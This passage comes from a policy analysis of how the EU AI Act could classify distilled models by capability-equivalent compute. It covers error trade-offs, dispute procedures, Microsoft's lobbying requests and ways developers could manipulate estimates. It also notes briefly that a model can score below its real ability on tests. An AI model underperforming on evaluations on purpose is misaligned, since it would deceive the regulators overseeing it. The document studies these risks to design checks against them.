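The number of mistakes also depends on how many students are at each level, and there are likely to be many more below the threshold than above it. Suppose a market has 50 students at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 at 5 × 10^24, 10 at 2 × 10^25 and 4 at 5 × 10^25. The lower-bound rule would wrongly cover almost none of the 70 students below the threshold but miss about 8 of the 14 above it. The upper-bound rule would miss almost none but wrongly cover about 26. The central-estimate rule would wrongly cover 3 or 4 and miss 1 or 2.

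So the central estimate makes the fewest mistakes, which is the right aim only if both kinds are equally bad. If p is the probability that a student is really above the threshold, the expected harm of exempting it is p times the cost of a miss, and the expected harm of covering it is 1 − p times the cost of wrong coverage. The regulator should cover the student when

p > cost of wrong coverage / (cost of wrong coverage + cost of a miss)

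With a 90 percent interval, the lower-bound rule requires p to be at least 95 percent, which is sensible if wrongly covering a model is 19 times as bad as missing one. The upper-bound rule requires only 5 percent, which is sensible if missing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly covering one. Few lawmakers would defend either ratio for the full set of duties. An unnecessary evaluation programme can ruin a developer that spent $1.2 million on training, but a missed model could contribute to serious harm.

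The consequences of a mistake are very different if the estimate leads only to closer testing. An unnecessary test takes some of the developer's time and some of the regulator's money, so even a low probability that the model is over the threshold is enough to justify testing. Erben and colleagues would use ordinary compute thresholds in much the same way, and the case for doing so is stronger when the measure has a larger error.

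The regulator should probably use both ends of the interval. If the lower bound is above 10^25 FLOP, the full duties apply at once. If the upper bound is below it, the student is exempt. If the interval includes the threshold, the regulator tests the student further before deciding. In the invented market, about 6 students would have duties at once, nearly all of them correctly. About 34 would need testing and 44 would be exempt. That is a lot of testing, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the supply of outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first.

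The closer test has to add new information. Rerunning the same benchmarks and comparing the student with the same curve would reduce the noise but repeat any error in the curve. The direct comparison suggested earlier, with a single from-scratch model at 10^25 FLOP, would remove the extrapolation. If this reduced the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5, the hypothetical student's interval would run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25, entirely above the threshold. The regulator could also test directly for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and a clear result from those tests should count for more than any estimate of compute.

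Some student models will still be too close to the threshold to classify confidently after that. For these, using the central estimate is the least bad way to decide, because the remaining error is small and another round of testing would resolve too little to justify the effort.

The rule also has to specify whether a developer may release a model while the tests are under way. For a model that runs only on the developer's own machines, the regulator could allow release and impose the duties later if the result requires them. A developer cannot take back published weights, so for open models the testing should come before release.

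## How developers could dispute or manipulate an estimate

If a regulator estimates the hypothetical student's C_eq at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 6 × 10^24 to 5.4 × 10^25, its developer can reasonably reply that the true figure may be below the EU threshold. Many disputes over C_eq would probably be honest like this one, because the estimate depends on choices that experts disagree about. The EU already has a procedure for developers who think the compute threshold misclassifies their model, but lawmakers designed it for a number that developers count themselves.

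### Contesting a classification in the EU

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they often have to do this before the model exists. The Commission's guidelines ask them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the developer arrived at it.

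With its notification, a developer can submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated", and the guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer should provide benchmark results, measured or forecast, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training methods and the tools the model is likely to use. Safeguards don't count, so a developer can't avoid the classification by promising to control a dangerous model well.

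The Commission decides whether the developer's arguments rebut the presumption. The arguments must "manifestly" call it into question, and the Commission takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must give the developer a draft decision, access to the file and a chance to respond.

The developer has the full duties while it waits for the Commission's answer. If the Commission accepts its case, those duties end when the Commission informs it. But the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been misleading, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

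A developer can separately appeal a designation by asking for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### If the contested number were an estimate

Because C_eq requires a finished model, the two weeks would have to run from the date of the estimate. Erben and colleagues note that developers may struggle to rebut the presumption before training, when they can only compare the planned model with existing ones. A dispute about C_eq would have the advantage that both sides could test the model, although it might take place after release.

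The bigger difference is in the evidence. At present, a developer can accept that it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and argue from benchmark forecasts that the model will be weak anyway. With C_eq, the contested figure already incorporates benchmark results and scaling laws, so the rebuttal is just a second estimate. Suppose the student's developer hires experts who estimate 7 × 10^24 FLOP. This hardly undermines the regulator's estimate, since the regulator's range already includes that figure. But if such a rival estimate were enough, any developer whose range included the threshold could win.

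A developer who disputes an estimate should therefore have to identify a particular choice or error. The table lists the main ones, with examples from the earlier estimates.

| Point in dispute | What the developer could argue | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The test measures one narrow skill | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP on AIME but 8 × 10^24 on GPQA Diamond, for R1's 14-billion-parameter student |
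| Test conditions | The reference models had less help | About 16-fold on AIME, if R1's 7-billion-parameter student gets 64 attempts and a majority vote and the reference models get one attempt |
| Reference recipe | The recipe is outdated or badly tuned | About 3-fold for each year, on the standard estimate of progress |
| Interval | The regulator has understated its error | A central estimate of 3.5 × 10^25 has a lower end of 1.2 × 10^25 with a threefold error, but 8.8 × 10^24 with a fourfold one |

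The 16-fold figure is only a rough indication of the scale of the problem, because it relies on an approximate rate of 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. Disputes about test conditions are the easiest to settle, because a third party can rerun the models under equal conditions. An objection to the benchmark is an objection to the rule itself, and the regulator should address it before testing any developer's model.

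Developers will sometimes be right to object to the reference curve, but a regulator can't rely on them to find its mistakes. The faulty Chinchilla fit went uncorrected for two years until outsiders fixed it. It made C_eq far too low, so no developer would have had a reason to complain. Independent researchers therefore need access to the reference models and their losses too.

Reassessment after six months would also need a new rule. If C_eq is fixed at release, as suggested earlier, developers can't cite an update to the recipe as a new reason for reassessment. Errors in the original curve may not count as new either, since they existed when the regulator made its decision, but ignoring them would be absurd. The regulator should correct them for every affected model at once.

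### Who should have to prove what

A developer can fairly bear the burden of proof in a dispute over a direct count of compute, because it has the records. That reason doesn't apply to C_eq, where the regulator chose the recipe and owns the reference models. Nor can the student's developer be expected to pay for a rival series of reference models.

Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal because the estimate is so uncertain. If 90 percent of errors are within a factor of three, a central estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP leaves about a 19 percent chance that the true figure is below the 10^25 threshold. The chance is somewhat higher if most student models are well below the threshold. A regulator that had to be 95 percent sure the model was above the threshold would lose this case, and so would a developer that had to be 95 percent sure it was below. For any central estimate between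 about 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whichever side bears such a strict burden loses.

It seems best to divide the burden of proof according to who has the information. The regulator should have to show that it followed its published method and that its error range is realistic. If the whole range is then above the threshold, the developer should have to identify a specific mistake and show that correcting it would change the outcome. It could often do this cheaply by rerunning the published reference models with different settings.

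The developer should have to prove what only it can know, such as its training compute and whether the tested model is the one its customers use. If it refuses to give the testers proper access, the regulator should be allowed to use the upper end of the estimate's range. Otherwise a developer could benefit from making its model hard to measure.

### What industry has asked for

When the Commission consulted on its draft guidelines in 2025, an association of business software companies warned that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may misidentify which companies the law covers (BSA, 2025).

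An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, contains a more detailed list of requests. According to the register's entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary wrote the paper and sent it to the federal economics ministry on 23 June 2025.

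Microsoft regards capability evaluations as the best measure in principle. It accepts compute for now because benchmarks saturate, go out of use quickly and lack standard procedures, but it wants a capability-based approach as an "optional alternative". A lot depends on who would have the option. If developers could choose, the rule would become

regulated compute = min(C_student, C_eq)

which is the opposite of the rule proposed earlier, with the larger figure. The from-scratch model with 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP of training and a C_eq of 9.4 × 10^24 could choose the capability test. The hypothetical student could choose the compute count. Neither would have any systemic-risk duties.

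The paper also shows how Microsoft would compare models. A draft of the EU's code of practice would have let companies skip some safety work for a model derived, for instance by distillation, from one they had already assessed. One condition was that the new model score no higher than the original, within a negligible margin of error, on all leading benchmarks of general capability. Microsoft wanted it to be enough to meet this condition in a majority of the relevant categories. It suggested six categories: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long inputs, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering.

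Some leniency is statistically justified. A derived model exactly as capable as the original has an even chance of scoring higher on any one test, so with six independent tests and no margin of error, it would pass all six less than 2 percent of the time. But under a majority rule, a derived model could be far better than the original at autonomous work and software engineering, the skills most useful for cyberattacks, and still qualify by passing the other four tests. A realistic margin of error on every test would solve the statistical problem without creating this loophole.

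Microsoft also opposed counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely train on everything they generate, and that they can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. The Commission kept the requirement in its final guidelines a month later. The requirement covers discarded data too, so developers don't have to separate the compute behind the data they keep. If the developer of the hypothetical distilled student kept one in ten of the teacher's answers, Microsoft's proposal would have cut the count from 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^24. Microsoft has an interest in the rule, since it trained Phi-2 partly on synthetic text.

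Its last relevant request was to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend the same because they think the present threshold covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the hypothetical student would be below it on every measure discussed so far, even at the upper end of its C_eq range.

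### How a developer could manipulate the result

A developer that wants a low C_eq could push for tests on which its model is relatively weak. The Gemma student with 4 billion parameters was far weaker at factual recall than at mathematics, so its developer would benefit from recommending a test of factual recall. A developer could also ask for test settings that help the reference models more than its own.

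A developer could submit a weaker version of the model than the one it plans to sell, or wait until after the assessment to add some abilities in an update. A model can also score below its real ability on a test, whether or not its developer intends this.

Developers could also try to influence the choice of reference recipe, because a more efficient recipe lowers C_eq for every student. If a developer persuades the regulator to adopt a recipe three times as efficient as the one typical from-scratch developers use, the hypothetical student's C_eq drops from 1.8 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to reveal the recipe, which leading companies would be reluctant to do. Large companies might prefer an inefficient recipe, because their own models exceed the threshold anyway and a higher C_eq would bring their smaller competitors under the same duties.

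The best evidence that companies select favourable results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. The organisers had let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

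Singh and colleagues then measured how much this could help. They entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but a company that can discard its lower scores benefits even from differences due to chance. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

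A developer could use the same method to get a low estimate instead of a high one. Suppose it can submit ten equally capable versions of the hypothetical student, each tested on its own set of 200 questions, and choose which result to keep. With the standard error calculated earlier, a factor of 1.9, the lowest of the ten estimates will typically be too low by a factor of about 2.7. The estimate would then be 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, without any change to the model. The remedy recommended for Chatbot Arena, making every result permanent and strictly limiting the number of versions, would work here too.

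Anthropic's uneven comparison of Claude with OpenAI's models, described earlier, is a more recent and less dramatic example. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose that they made these choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let the Commission see them without dictating them.

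### When the developer also wants high scores

All the evidence above comes from companies that wanted high benchmark scores. Customers compare these scores, so a developer that deliberately gets a low one may lose sales. It could give the regulator a low score and its customers a higher one, but the contradiction would be easy to spot.

This works only for skills that developers advertise. Programming scores are a major selling point, but no company wants to advertise that its model is good at designing pathogens. As Kaplan argued about loss, a bad result that customers never notice does the developer almost no harm. A company that uses its model only internally has no advertised scores.

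Advertised scores can also be too high. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. A regulator that converted such a score into compute would greatly overestimate the model's capability-equivalent compute. If the advertised score is much higher than the official one, the regulator should therefore retest the model rather than adopt the higher score.

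### Checks and their gaps

| Risk | Check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on the test questions | Unpublished questions | Practice on similar questions; leaks after repeated use |
| Favourable tests or settings | Independent testing with fixed settings | Skills that the fixed tests leave out |
| Deliberately low official scores | Comparison with advertised scores | Dangerous skills and internal models |
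| An unusually efficient recipe | A reference curve fixed before anyone submits a model | Lobbying while the regulator chooses the recipe |
| A weaker version, or abilities held back | Retesting after release | Harm before the retest; small differences |
| Any deliberate deception | Penalties | Deception that looks like ordinary error |

Equal preparation before the test, described earlier, would reduce the advantage from practising on similar questions.

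The European Commission can test models independently under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, which helps keep unpublished test questions secret. If outside experts run the tests, the Commission must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who lacks independence.

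The AI Act provides these powers for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks. A rule based on C_eq should state that the Commission may also use them to estimate C_eq, including for models it has not yet classified. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

A retest needs many questions to reveal a manipulated score. Suppose the official test and the retest each have 200 new questions and the model scores around 60 percent. The two scores have to differ by almost 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer could hide a sixfold difference in C_eq. With 2,000 questions in each test, a difference of 3 points is enough, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. Using the same questions both times would also reduce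 the noise, but the developer might have seen them before the retest.

Because the guidelines count an updated model as the same model, an update doesn't start a new assessment by itself. Several small updates could add up to a large improvement without any of them looking substantial. The regulator should retest on an unannounced schedule, and whenever the developer advertises a big jump in scores.

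Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Act sets the limit at the higher of the two, so even a small company could owe far more than it spent on training. Deception is difficult to prove, however. If a score makes C_eq too low by a factor of two, that is within the estimate's normal error, so the regulator needs internal documents or witnesses to show intent. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

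### Counting what the developer spent

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting the resources a developer used instead of measuring performance, which would avoid most of these disputes. The count covers everything used in the project, including the teacher's training, data preparation, failed experiments and discarded versions. Work that only reduces risks to society is exempt, so that developers don't cut safety work to stay below a threshold.

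DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek's R1 model, but its reported cost of under $6 million did not include the cost of R1. Simply adding the two models' costs would count the same pre-training twice, though, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model.

Free, open resources are also exempt, since anyone can use them and nobody can reliably trace the compute used to make them. Casper and colleagues note that a developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a component just before using it. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. This would remove the incentive the EU guidelines give a developer to publish its own teacher model's answers before training on them.

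The developer would document all of this in an itemised report that gives reasons for every estimate and exemption and that an auditor can check. The table shows the principles applied to the hypothetical student, excluding failed experiments. The student's C_eq is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in every row.

| Source of the teacher's outputs | Compute counted (FLOP) | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
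| The developer's own teacher | 4.5 × 10^25 | Chip and cloud records for all the work |
| A formal partner's teacher | 4.5 × 10^25 | Both companies' records and their contract |
| Outputs bought from another company | About 9.2 × 10^24 | Invoices, with the compute estimated |
| A free open-weight teacher that the developer runs | 9.2 × 10^24 | The developer's chip and cloud records |
| Outputs that others published for free | 1.2 × 10^24 | Where the data came from and when |

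When the developer owns the teacher, accounting works better than C_eq in several ways. The auditor checks what happened, the developer can predict the result before training, and nobody has to agree on a reference recipe. Accounting is still a poor guide to capability, as the student with 100 million parameters showed.

Compute records are not foolproof. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute calculated in two ways, from the chips used and from the model's size and data. But they would treat a mismatch as evidence of a violation only if the two figures differ by an implausible amount, more than a factor of ten. Cloud companies could confirm the totals from their own data, though the regulator may need new legal powers to obtain it.

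If another company owns the teacher, the count falls below the EU threshold. The principles cover what a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, so on the most natural reading they leave out a supplier's training run. The student's developer also doesn't know how much compute went into each answer it bought. Casper and colleagues would let it estimate that compute from the price. They would also set a separate threshold for cost, because the developer knows exactly what it paid even when the supplier keeps the compute secret. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, 10 trillion tokens would cost $10 million, more than eight times as much as the student's own training run. An auditor would be unlikely to miss that expense, but it is still far below a cost threshold of $100 million.

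The teacher's owner could confirm how many tokens it sold, although it may be a competitor with an interest in the outcome. If the student's developer collected the outputs through disguised accounts, the connection may not appear in either company's records. C_eq has a clear advantage here because the tester needs access only to the student.

A regulator could check the itemised report and C_eq against each other. If a developer lists no teacher but its model has an equivalence ratio of 15, either its training methods are exceptionally good or something is missing from the report. Only the developer knows which, so it should have to explain the ratio.
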